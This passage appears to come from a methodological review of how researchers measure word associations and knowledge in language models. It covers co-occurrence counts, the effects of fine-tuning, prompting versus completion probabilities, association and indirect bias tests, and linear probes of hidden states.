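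The pass rate measures whether the model adjusts a link to its context, not how strong the link is, so it can't show that co-occurrence hardly affects associations. A very strong association can lower the pass rate. If "fast" is already close to the most likely word after "Airplanes are", mentioning a strong engine can't raise its score much. Helpful contexts raised the target's score in 82% of comparisons in the smallest Pythia model, but in only about half in the largest models. Mun and colleagues suspect that the largest models had memorised the basic statement more strongly.

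The pair "blueberries" and "rich in antioxidants" may be an example of this. It had one of the lowest pass rates, even though its PMI was 8.2, against a median of 3.2. About 67% of the excerpts that mentioned both stated the rule, compared with a median of 0.7%.

To test whether the form of the text matters, Mun and colleagues trained models of 68 million parameters from scratch on children's stories. They added stories about two invented categories, "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. Because the words were new, the models could learn about them only from these stories. Each model got a different kind of story or a mixture, and the results are averages over 265 checkpoints from the last quarter of training.

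With stories that repeated the rule, such as "Valins are poor", the bare statement scored at least as high as one with an irrelevant adjective ("Short valins are poor") in 90% of comparisons, and a helpful context, such as having no money, raised the score in only 3%. With stories that tied the feature to a circumstance, such as a flood that leaves valins poor, the bare statement scored at least as high in 35% of comparisons, and a helpful context raised the score in 62%. With stories about exceptions, the bare statement scored at least as high as the one with an irrelevant adjective in only 17% of comparisons.

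Every exception story contained both "valin" and "poor", usually in a sentence such as "This valin is not poor". A simple co-occurrence count would treat these stories like the ones that stated the rule, but the models learned something different from them. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in Pythia and OLMo 3 because the researchers controlled the training text, though it comes from two invented categories and very small models. The overall pass rates were also fairly close, from about 41% for exceptions to 51% for the full mixture.

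### What later training changed

The second stage of pretraining changed OLMo 2's link between years and tenses, but instruction tuning left it almost unchanged. Tuning had a much larger effect on the year the model gave when asked directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the pretrained OLMo 2 1B ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is", and its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model gave 2023 every time, which was the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

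To test whether those data caused the change, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on altered versions of them. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year, it answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Across eight such shifts, the stated year was always within one year of the target. The year implied by the tenses matched the target only once. It moved to 2040 for a target of 2041 but stayed near 2020 for all four past targets.

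So one model can have two associations with the present year that come from different bodies of text. A researcher who compared the stated year only with the pretraining data would find a poor match and might wrongly conclude that training text doesn't explain the stated year. For an instruction-tuned model, a corpus comparison has to include the fine-tuning data.

Even those data may not explain a change. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B after each of four training stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on tasks with checkable solutions. After each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify the person's gender. Another model then classified the character's gender. It was right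 90.5% of the time on stories whose prompts had specified the gender.

The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first of the later stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of female characters from 50% to about 76% in one occupation, or from 10% to about 26% in another. But occupations still differed greatly, and the model remained least likely to make a character female in the most male-dominated ones. Across all four stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

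Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used for the first of these later stages. Female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

Part of the increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. The three later versions all got the same instruction, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14 among them. But their estimates are uncertain enough that this rise could be partly chance. The study also measured finished stories, not completion probabilities, so a zero-shot score might have changed by a different amount.

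Gadhia and colleagues cite a study by Thaler and colleagues (2026) that did trace links between gender and occupation back to pretraining. In that study, an earlier base model, OLMo-7B, exaggerated the biases in its pretraining text. Instruction tuning made the representation of men and women somewhat more even but preserved the occupational stereotypes. In both studies, later training changed how often women appeared overall more than it changed which jobs the model linked with women. Measuring only women's overall share could therefore make it seem that tuning had removed a stereotype when the differences between occupations remained.

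### Links that counts can miss

A co-occurrence count measures how often two words appear together, but not how often the text states a particular relation between them. For example, Paris is both the capital of France and its largest city, and the count for "France" and "Paris" doesn't distinguish between these facts. Merullo and colleagues cite Elsahar and colleagues (2018), who found that co-occurrence is a fairly accurate substitute for counting stated facts. That is plausible for capitals, since texts that mention a country and its capital together often make the connection clear.

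Counting how often two words appear together is a less plausible way to find stereotypes in text than to find facts, and Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations out of their study. They give the example that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". The text may express the link through names and pronouns, as in "the pilot took off his cap". A count of "pilot" and "man" would miss that sentence but include one about a pilot who waved to a man on the runway.

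Different wordings cause a similar problem. The Pile contains the name "Princess Diana" 27,094 times, but a search for that name misses passages that call her "Diana, Princess of Wales" or "Lady Di". Adding more names to the search helps, but short ones like "Diana" also match other people. Such an undercount could make a correct high score look like a false positive.

Counts also miss indirect links, as in Mehri and Schütze's example of the woman raised in France whose native language the text never mentions. A model might likewise link "cello" and "viola" only because both occur near words such as "bow" and "string". Michaelov and colleagues found some support for this idea. After they controlled for word frequency and 5-grams, words similar in meaning to their context still had higher probabilities. But 5-grams span only five words, so some of these words may have co-occurred with their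 context at longer distances in the training text.

However, models don't always combine two links into a third. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year in their prompt with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after OLMo 2's training text ends, so a model that linked the event to its year and the year to a tense should have favoured the present or future. Across 29 events, the four models they tested mostly favoured the past tense, whether the event was past or future. The models may not have linked the events to their dates, or they may have followed the wording of reports about sporting events, which are mostly in the past tense.

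Counts can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether a pair with a high count and a low score is a missed association, so the researcher has to test the model another way.

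## Other ways of questioning the same model

If "violin" and "rosin" often occur together in the training text but "rosin" gets a low score, a researcher can question the same model in another way. This takes no further training and no access to hidden states, and it works even when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities. Each method favours different associations:

| Method | Example of what the model gets | Associations it favours |
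|---|---|---|
| Completion probability | "These words are associated: violin and" | Those with words that fit the template and are common in text |
| Direct question | "Is rosin associated with violins?" | Those that instruction tuning hasn't taught the model to deny |
| Forced choice | "Violin" and a list of words, with a request to pick the closest | Any that are stronger than the others on the list, even if weak |
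| Free association | "Violin", with a request for the first words that come to mind | The few strongest, mostly with common words |
| Indirect task | A list of words, with a request to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each | Differences between two groups, even small ones |
| Stated probability | A request to estimate how often people would answer "rosin" | Those that the model has learned people have |

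### Direct questions and completion probabilities

Early comparisons found that scoring a model's continuations revealed more than asking the model directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They compared the probabilities of the two last words, then named both words in a question and asked which was more likely to come next. They also compared the two methods on grammar and on predicting the last word of a sentence. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation.

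Reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked best. Results from questions agreed less with the probabilities as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model also has to interpret the question and answer in the requested form.

Wagner and Abend's objection, that probabilities after a question should differ from those after plain text, doesn't explain this result. An ideal model would still give "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" in both cases, so the two methods should be equally accurate.

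*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. The sentence pairs most like an association test differed in one word, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Each of the six models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 91% to 93% of these pairs. But Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of the four questions they were asked about plausibility.

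Mistral did better on some questions. The table gives its results for harder sentence pairs that swap two people's roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Which of the two sentences is more plausible? | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| How plausible is this sentence, from 1 to 7? | 46% | 61% | 50% |
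| Is this sentence plausible, yes or no? | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Tuning lowered the accuracy of the model's probabilities from 82% to 73% but raised the accuracy of its answers. When asked to compare the sentences in each pair, the tuned model chose the right one 84% of the time, so the drop doesn't mean that it had lost the knowledge. A researcher who used only its probabilities would have underestimated what it knew, though less than one who used only the yes-or-no question.

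Chance is 25% on the yes-or-no question because the model has to answer "yes" to the plausible sentence and "no" to the other. The base model's 14% suggests it often gave both sentences the same answer. Control pairs are especially important with yes-or-no questions because a model may answer "yes" for every pair.

Even when researchers ask a model a question, recording only its answer can lose information. Llama-2-70B had appeared to make mistakes on a set of comprehension questions when researchers recorded only which of two answers it gave. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers and found that the correct one was more probable on every item.

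Some distinctions don't show up in completion probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of a "he" that could refer to either John or Bill. The word has the same probability in both cases, so the researcher has to ask the model which man the pronoun refers to. Similarly, a high probability for "bow" after "violin" doesn't show whether the model links violins with the stick that players use or with a ribbon.

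### Larger and newer models

The advantage of probabilities over direct questions shrinks as models improve, and sometimes reverses. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on just over 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. Probabilities were more accurate than questions in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in the larger ones.

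The most recent comparison, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), tested whether 17 instruction-tuned models had learned which word a sentence should stress. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

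The probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in all 17 models. In the smaller models, they were also more accurate than asking the model to choose between the two sentences or to judge one sentence at a time. But some larger models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences. The best result was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B with one of two wordings of that question. Judging one sentence at a time was generally the weakest method.

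Pasternak suggests that these models rarely write bold or capitalised words unless asked. Both sentences are therefore unlikely outputs, which makes the difference between their probabilities less reliable. In a forced choice, the prompt already contains both sentences, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model is to write them.

To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation, as in "$:#yesterday#:$". Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for probabilities, even after he allowed for their often higher starting accuracy. Forced choice did significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and question wording, up from 5 with the usual markers.

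The same reasoning could apply to associations. A model may rarely write "rosin" because the word is uncommon, but it doesn't have to write the word if the question already contains it. PMI also corrects for rarity, but it needs an accurate baseline probability. Neither Song and colleagues nor Pasternak tested word associations, so we don't know how large a model must be before questioning it reveals more associations than measuring its probabilities does. Hodel and colleagues' main tests of RPAM used models with at most 7 billion parameters, a size at which probabilities usually did better than questions in these studies.

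### Whether answers report the model's own probabilities

In Song and colleagues' study, both methods were usually right, but they often failed on different sentences. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only 86.5%. So one method's failure on a particular pair is poor evidence that the other will fail too.

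Song and colleagues also tested whether models answer such questions by drawing on their own probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models compared differed only in the random values they had before training. After accounting for how similar the models were, Song and colleagues found no extra agreement between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

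This control is important because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, and that similarity could otherwise be mistaken for self-knowledge. But failing to find self-knowledge doesn't prove there is none, and Pasternak points out that the conclusion rests on such null results. He suggests that a model may use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce one.

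If he is right, a model that gives "rosin" a low probability but correctly answers that violinists use it hasn't contradicted itself. The answer can be good evidence of an association if the model also rejects control pairs, but it doesn't show that the probability was calculated incorrectly.

### Forced choice and free association

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of association task. Using 5,000 common English nouns, they collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight instruction-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

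In the forced-choice task, the model got one noun as a cue and 16 others as candidates, and picked the two most related to the cue. The researchers used 313 lists of candidates per cue, so that every other noun appeared with it once. In the free-association task, the model got only the cue and gave five single-word associates, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Each task produced just over 600 usable answers per cue.

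The researchers then calculated how similar the answers to different cues were. If "dog" and "cat" led a model to choose many of the same words, the two cues counted as similar. They compared these similarities with those between the model's hidden states for the same nouns. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older set of word embeddings that contains no information about the particular model, reached 0.20.

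Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse responses. In free association, a model can answer with any word, so two related cues may have few answers in common. It might answer "dog" with "leash" and "bark", but "wolf" with "pack" and "howl". In forced choice, all the answers come from the same 5,000 nouns, so overlaps are much more likely. Each noun also appears with a given cue only once, so the 600 or so forced choices for that cue are all different words, whereas in free association the model can repeat the same few words.

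The study shows that forced choice matched hidden-state similarity better than free association did. It doesn't show that either method would find more associations than a zero-shot score, because it measured which words the models chose and not the probabilities they gave them. The comparison may also favour forced choice because its prompt asks for the nouns most related in meaning. Hidden states may reflect similarity more than association between unlike things, such as a dog and a leash.

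Forced choice is also much less reliable for a single pair than for the overall pattern, for the same reasons as a rank cutoff. A model that picks two of 16 candidates at random has a 12.5% chance of picking any given unrelated noun. It can also miss a related noun because two others are more strongly associated. To test one pair, a researcher would have to repeat the choice with many different lists and compare the result with those for unrelated words.

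Free association has a different weakness, which is that a model can keep giving the same answer and leave out other associations it has learned. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, asked three instruction-tuned models for associates of 490 cues, 100 times each, and compared their first answers with those of about 100 people per cue. For "beach", people gave 30 different first answers, and 47% of them said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B gave 17 different answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave four, and Qwen2.5-32B answered "sand" all 100 times. Qwen has surely learned that beaches also go with waves and holidays, but its first answers did not show this.

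The words models gave were also more common than those people gave. Rodriguez and colleagues compared how often each answer and its cue occur in Wikipedia. People's average answer was about as common as its cue, while Qwen's were typically 4.7 times as common. A rare word such as "rosin" is therefore at a disadvantage, as it is with raw probability. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less typical of what people say.

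If a model doesn't produce a word in free association, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't link the word to the cue. A word it does produce is better evidence of a link than a forced choice, because the prompt didn't suggest the word and the model could have given any other.

### Indirect tests of stereotypes

Instruction tuning can teach a model to reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. GPT-4 did well on such direct tests. For example, when a question about social groups didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore developed two less direct tests in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

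In the word association test, the model gets a list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" after each of 14 school subjects. It assigned seven subjects to each label. Five of the seven boys' subjects were sciences, and five of the seven girls' subjects were humanities. The bias score adds these two shares and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means every word followed the stereotype.

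Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They found bias for 19 of the stereotypes. The average score differed from zero with a *t* value of 76.39, which is so high partly because they used 33,600 prompts. Dividing *t* by the square root of the number of prompts shows that the average was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, which is between small and medium by Cohen's labels.

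In the second test, the model makes a decision. For instance, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across 26,529 decisions, the average was about 0.22 standard deviations from an even split (*t* = 36.25). If each result was a single choice between two options, about 61% of the decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group. GPT-4 showed less bias when it assessed one person at a time with a yes-or-no answer.

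Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt to test whether the two measures are related. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. But GPT-4 made the decision straight after writing the word pairs, so the pairs may have influenced it.

The word test has since given similar results in other studies. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used it on seven models that showed no bias when asked directly. In most cases, the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" more often than the reverse. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having models reason before answering reduced the bias in some cases but not in others.

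### What the indirect tests measure

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) says such tests have the advantage of resembling the way psychologists measure implicit bias in people. But Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their test's scores directly with people's, because it counts word choices instead of reaction times. They also say that an indirect test doesn't show whether an association is unconscious, in people or in models. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) similarly uses associations to diagnose a model's behaviour, without assuming anything like a human subconscious.

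The evidence conflicts on whether models can recognise these biases in their own answers. GPT-4 largely failed to do so when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its responses. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when asked whether it could be wrong. The word "implicit" may therefore better describe how the researcher asked the question than how the model stores the association.

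The test also has no option for "neither". If a model has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding", the stereotype may be the only relevant information it has. Its choice could show that it has learned the stereotype exists without showing that it would treat Julia and Ben differently. This is a serious problem for predicting discrimination, but less so for finding out whether the model has learned the link.

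A high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. A model that gives "Julia" a slightly higher probability for every wedding word and "Ben" a slightly higher probability for every office word could get the maximum score of 1. The pairings in one answer also aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context and may continue the pattern. GPT-4 once assigned all eight positive words on a list to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". This result is disturbing, but it may be closer to one observation than to 16 independent ones.

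The main limitation is that Bai and colleagues compared the word test with direct questions and with embeddings from separate OpenAI models, but not with completion probabilities. Their results show that direct questions can miss stereotyped associations, but not that a zero-shot score would miss them. RPAM found all ten associations it tested in Mistral-7B-Instruct, so completion probabilities can also reveal stereotypes in a tuned model.

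Bai and colleagues' test and RPAM can find only the associations a researcher has thought to test. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) instead had three models write stories about people of different genders, races and religions in 87 everyday locations. Another language model then listed each character's traits, and the researchers looked for traits that were more common in some groups than in others. They found links that a standard list of stereotypes might not include, such as one between Black characters and successful entrepreneurs.

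Pan and colleagues use a fairly loose standard for linking a trait to a group. The trait has to be more common in that group than in the group where it is rarest, and its frequency has to differ significantly across groups at the 5% level. With four groups, the same trait could count as distinctive of three of them. Unless they correct for the number of traits they test, some unrelated traits will also pass by chance.

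Stories can also miss associations, because a link that doesn't appear in a model's usual stories may appear in its stories about conflict. The models' stories about two characters were mostly positive, with people helping each other and settling their differences. Pan and colleagues had to ask separately for stories with negative events to see a wider range of traits.

### Asking for the probability

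A researcher can also ask a model to state a probability as a number. *PromptNCE* uses such estimates to calculate PMI, and tests them against a collection of human free associations. There, 94% of people given the cue "shove" answered "push", while "push" made up only 0.05% of the answers to all cues. PMI compares these two figures, so the model has to estimate both.

The simplest method is to ask the model for each probability directly. Another is to list the true answer with four words drawn at random according to how often people give them, and ask the model to divide the probability among the five. *PromptNCE* adds a sixth option, "other". Without it, the listed words share all the probability, as in RPAM, even if most people would say something else.

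The exact question matters too. Suppose one word on the list is a real answer to the cue and the rest are random. The ideal probability that $v$ is the real answer is then

$$P(v \text{ is real} \mid x, C) = \frac{P(v \mid x)/P(v)}{\sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid x)/P(c)}$$

where $C$ is the list and $P(v)$ is how common the answer is across all cues. In the earlier invented example, "rosin" was 20 times as likely after "violin" as after the baseline, and "piano" was 0.83 times as likely. If those were the ratios in people's answers, "rosin" would have a 96% chance of being the real answer. But if the question were which of the two words people say more often after "violin", the answer would depend on their probabilities alone, and "rosin" would get only 3.8%. A small change in the question can therefore turn a measure of relative increase into one of raw frequency.

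*PromptNCE* tested the methods on 500 word pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how often people give a particular answer to a cue. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true figures was 0.45 when the list included "other", 0.21 when it didn't, and 0.35 for direct estimates. Combining these with estimates of how common each answer is gave correlations with true PMI of 0.70 with "other", 0.71 without it and 0.68 for direct estimates, which are too close to separate the methods. GPT-5.2 reached 0.74 with or without "other".

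The correlation of 0.70 overstates how well the method measures associations. In this collection, PMI depends much more on how rare an answer is overall than on how often it follows a particular cue. Ranking the pairs by the true rarity of the answer, without using the cue, gives a correlation of 0.86. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates of rarity with the true values, the correlation for *PromptNCE* rose from 0.70 to 0.88, only slightly above the 0.86 from rarity alone. The 0.45 is therefore a better guide to how well the model estimates the link between two words.

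These estimates also aren't strictly zero-shot, because the prompt includes four pairs and eight sample answers from the collection to help the model judge how common an answer is. The test presumably covers only pairs that at least one person produced, since the true PMI of a pair that nobody gave would be minus infinity. It therefore can't show how often the method would find a link between unrelated words.

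The closest comparison with probabilities read from a model used Llama 3.1. Its probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.43 for the version with 70 billion parameters and 0.24 for the one with 8 billion. Claude's estimates of what people would say correlated at 0.45, but the comparison involves different models, so it can't identify associations that either method missed. A correct estimate also shows only that Claude has learned something about human associations, and it may not match the probability Claude itself would give the word.

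The researchers asked Claude directly for the same 50 estimates ten times. The rankings from different runs correlated with each other at 0.86 on average, but each correlated with the human data at only about 0.43. Most of the error was therefore systematic, and averaging more answers would remove little of it.

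## Evidence from the model's hidden states

Completion probabilities and answers to questions both come from a model's output. A researcher who can run the model directly can also look at its hidden states, the numbers it computes in each layer. Even if "rosin" gets a low probability after "violin", the link between the two words may still be readable from those numbers.

### How a linear probe works

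The researcher first runs the model, without changing it, on a set of labelled examples and records the hidden states from one layer. For word pairs, the examples might be "guitar, pick", labelled as linked, and "guitar, ladder", labelled as unlinked. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to these states, usually by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{linked} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

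Here $h$ is the hidden state. Training finds a weight for each number in $h$ (together, $w$) and a constant $b$, so that linked pairs get high values and unlinked pairs get low ones. The researcher then tests the probe on pairs it was not trained on, such as "violin, rosin".

A model's output comes from a similar calculation. The logit of a word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's hidden state, with weights fixed by training. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) explain in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when a model has to answer yes or no, its choice depends only on whether the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is above zero. A probe can use any weights, in any layer, with any cutoff, so it can find information that hardly affects the output.

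The same freedom lets a probe find patterns unrelated to the link. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) therefore sets a strict standard for claiming that a hidden state encodes an answer. The probe must recover the right answer, and also the opposite answer when a small change to the text reverses the facts. Two control probes of the same form, one using a random direction, must do no better than chance. By this standard, a probe that links "violin" with "rosin" should report no link when "drum" replaces "violin".

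### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* compares a probe with output scores on the same facts in the same models. Its measure, $K$, is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Suppose the question is what violinists rub on their bows, and there are five possible answers. Two are correct, since "colophony" is another name for rosin. (The numbers are invented.)

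| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wax | no | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| rosin | yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| oil | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| chalk | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| colophony | yes | 0.0001 | 0.40 |

The two correct answers, "rosin" and "colophony", and the three incorrect ones, "oil", "chalk" and "wax", make six pairs. The output probability of "rosin" is higher than that of "oil" and "chalk" but lower than that of "wax", and the probability of "colophony" is lower than all three, so $K$ is 2/6, or 33%. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its $K$ is 100%. Three of the output's four failures occur because "colophony" is a rare word, not because the model lacks the knowledge.

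The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and another language model marked them right or wrong. If the true answer from their dataset was missing, they added it. The test was hard because the wrong answers were plausible enough for the model to generate them.

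They compared the probe with three output scores: the raw probability of the answer, its length-normalised probability, and the probability that the model judged the answer true. For the last score, they gave the model the question and one proposed answer, and it had to choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it probably had the information needed to tell the two answers apart. With questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model had any information about the subject.

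The probe had a higher $K$ than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score (57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama). These differences are relative, so a 40% gap doesn't mean that the output scores missed 40% of the facts the models knew. If an output score ranked half the pairs correctly, for example, a 40% gap would put the probe at 70%. The best output score was always the probability of judging an answer true, and for Llama it came fairly close to the probe. Much of what Llama's raw probabilities missed was therefore available without looking at its hidden states.

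One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Raw probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the judgement score five, and the probe all eight. One of the judgement score's three misses was a tie, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both at 0.980. Gemma may not have distinguished between the two answers, or the computer may have rounded two different scores near the maximum to the same value.

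But $K$ can be perfect even when the probe gives the correct answers low scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer on the list, including the correct ones.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the true one had a raw probability below 0.01. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the lists of candidate answers were long. The study's counts imply an average of more than 200 candidates for each question about a spouse. The model might still have produced some of the missing answers with more samples.

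The probe also made many mistakes. When the true answer was on every list, the probe's top-scored answer was right for 32% of the questions. The models' own answers, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, were right for 21%.

### Whether the probe's training created the gap

The probe was trained on labelled data, unlike the output scores, so some of its advantage might come from the labels. The probe couldn't have memorised the test answers, because the researchers removed every training question that was also in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no test answer was a person asked about in training. Halving the training data hardly changed the probe's performance, and training a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions.

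The probe ranked some answers first that the model almost never produced. This is strong evidence that it had not simply learned to favour likely answers, which it could have done because each correct training example was the model's own preferred answer.

Clues in the wording are harder to rule out. The researchers kept only training questions for which the model's answer matched the dataset's answer exactly, so the correct examples shared the dataset's style. They sampled the incorrect ones at a high temperature, which makes unusual wordings more likely. The true answers they added to the test lists came from the same dataset, so the probe may have detected their style. A classifier that used only the text of the questions and answers would show how much these clues helped, but the researchers report neither this nor a probe with shuffled labels.

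Villuri and colleagues found that such clues can predict correctness better than a probe does. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818, by a strict standard of correctness. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in *Inside-Out* probably reveal much less about whether they are correct.

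In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave the model an argument's premises and a conclusion, and trained a probe to detect whether the conclusion followed. Its AUC was 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. For invalid conclusions that only swapped two roles, keeping the same words, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. A test of word associations could use the same control. If the researcher removes "violin" from the text and a probe still labels "rosin" as linked to it, the probe isn't detecting a link between the two words.

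Another control is to test the probe on facts the model could not have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a linear probe scored 80% and 83% on two sets of facts from the training text, but 61% and 64% on two sets of questions about later events. For the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, it scored 71% and 78% on the first two sets and 51% on both of the others. A probe that had mainly learned the task from its labels should have scored about the same on both kinds of fact.

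The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Ye and colleagues removed every question about later events that any of the three OLMo 2 models answered correctly. They also report that rare facts were 84% separable in the hidden states, while the models expressed only 54% of them. This result supports *Inside-Out*, but the size of the gap is uncertain because guessing probably earns different scores on the two measures.

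### Whether better output scores would close the gap

*Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge as knowledge that a probe detects but no output score does. However, it tests only three output scores and leaves out PMI, which corrects for rare wordings. It also doesn't use the 2,000 labelled questions to improve the output scores.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-0.6B could tell if each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half of them did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" also reached 0.887 without any training. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always above the cutoff of zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model never answered no. Raising the cutoff could therefore correct many of the wrong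 answers.

Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the logit differences until about half fell below zero. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's lead over the logit difference shrank to 0.010 and 0.008. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore present in the output probabilities and missing only from the model's final answer.

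The base version of the smallest model also said yes almost every time, so instruction tuning didn't create the problem.

A shifted cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every logit difference wouldn't change that order. The judgement score already ranks answers by a difference of this kind, and the probe still did better. The findings may disagree because the tasks differ. Villuri and colleagues' models could work out the answer from the premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* tested facts that the models had to recall. *Inside-Out* also used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, which may be harder to reject.

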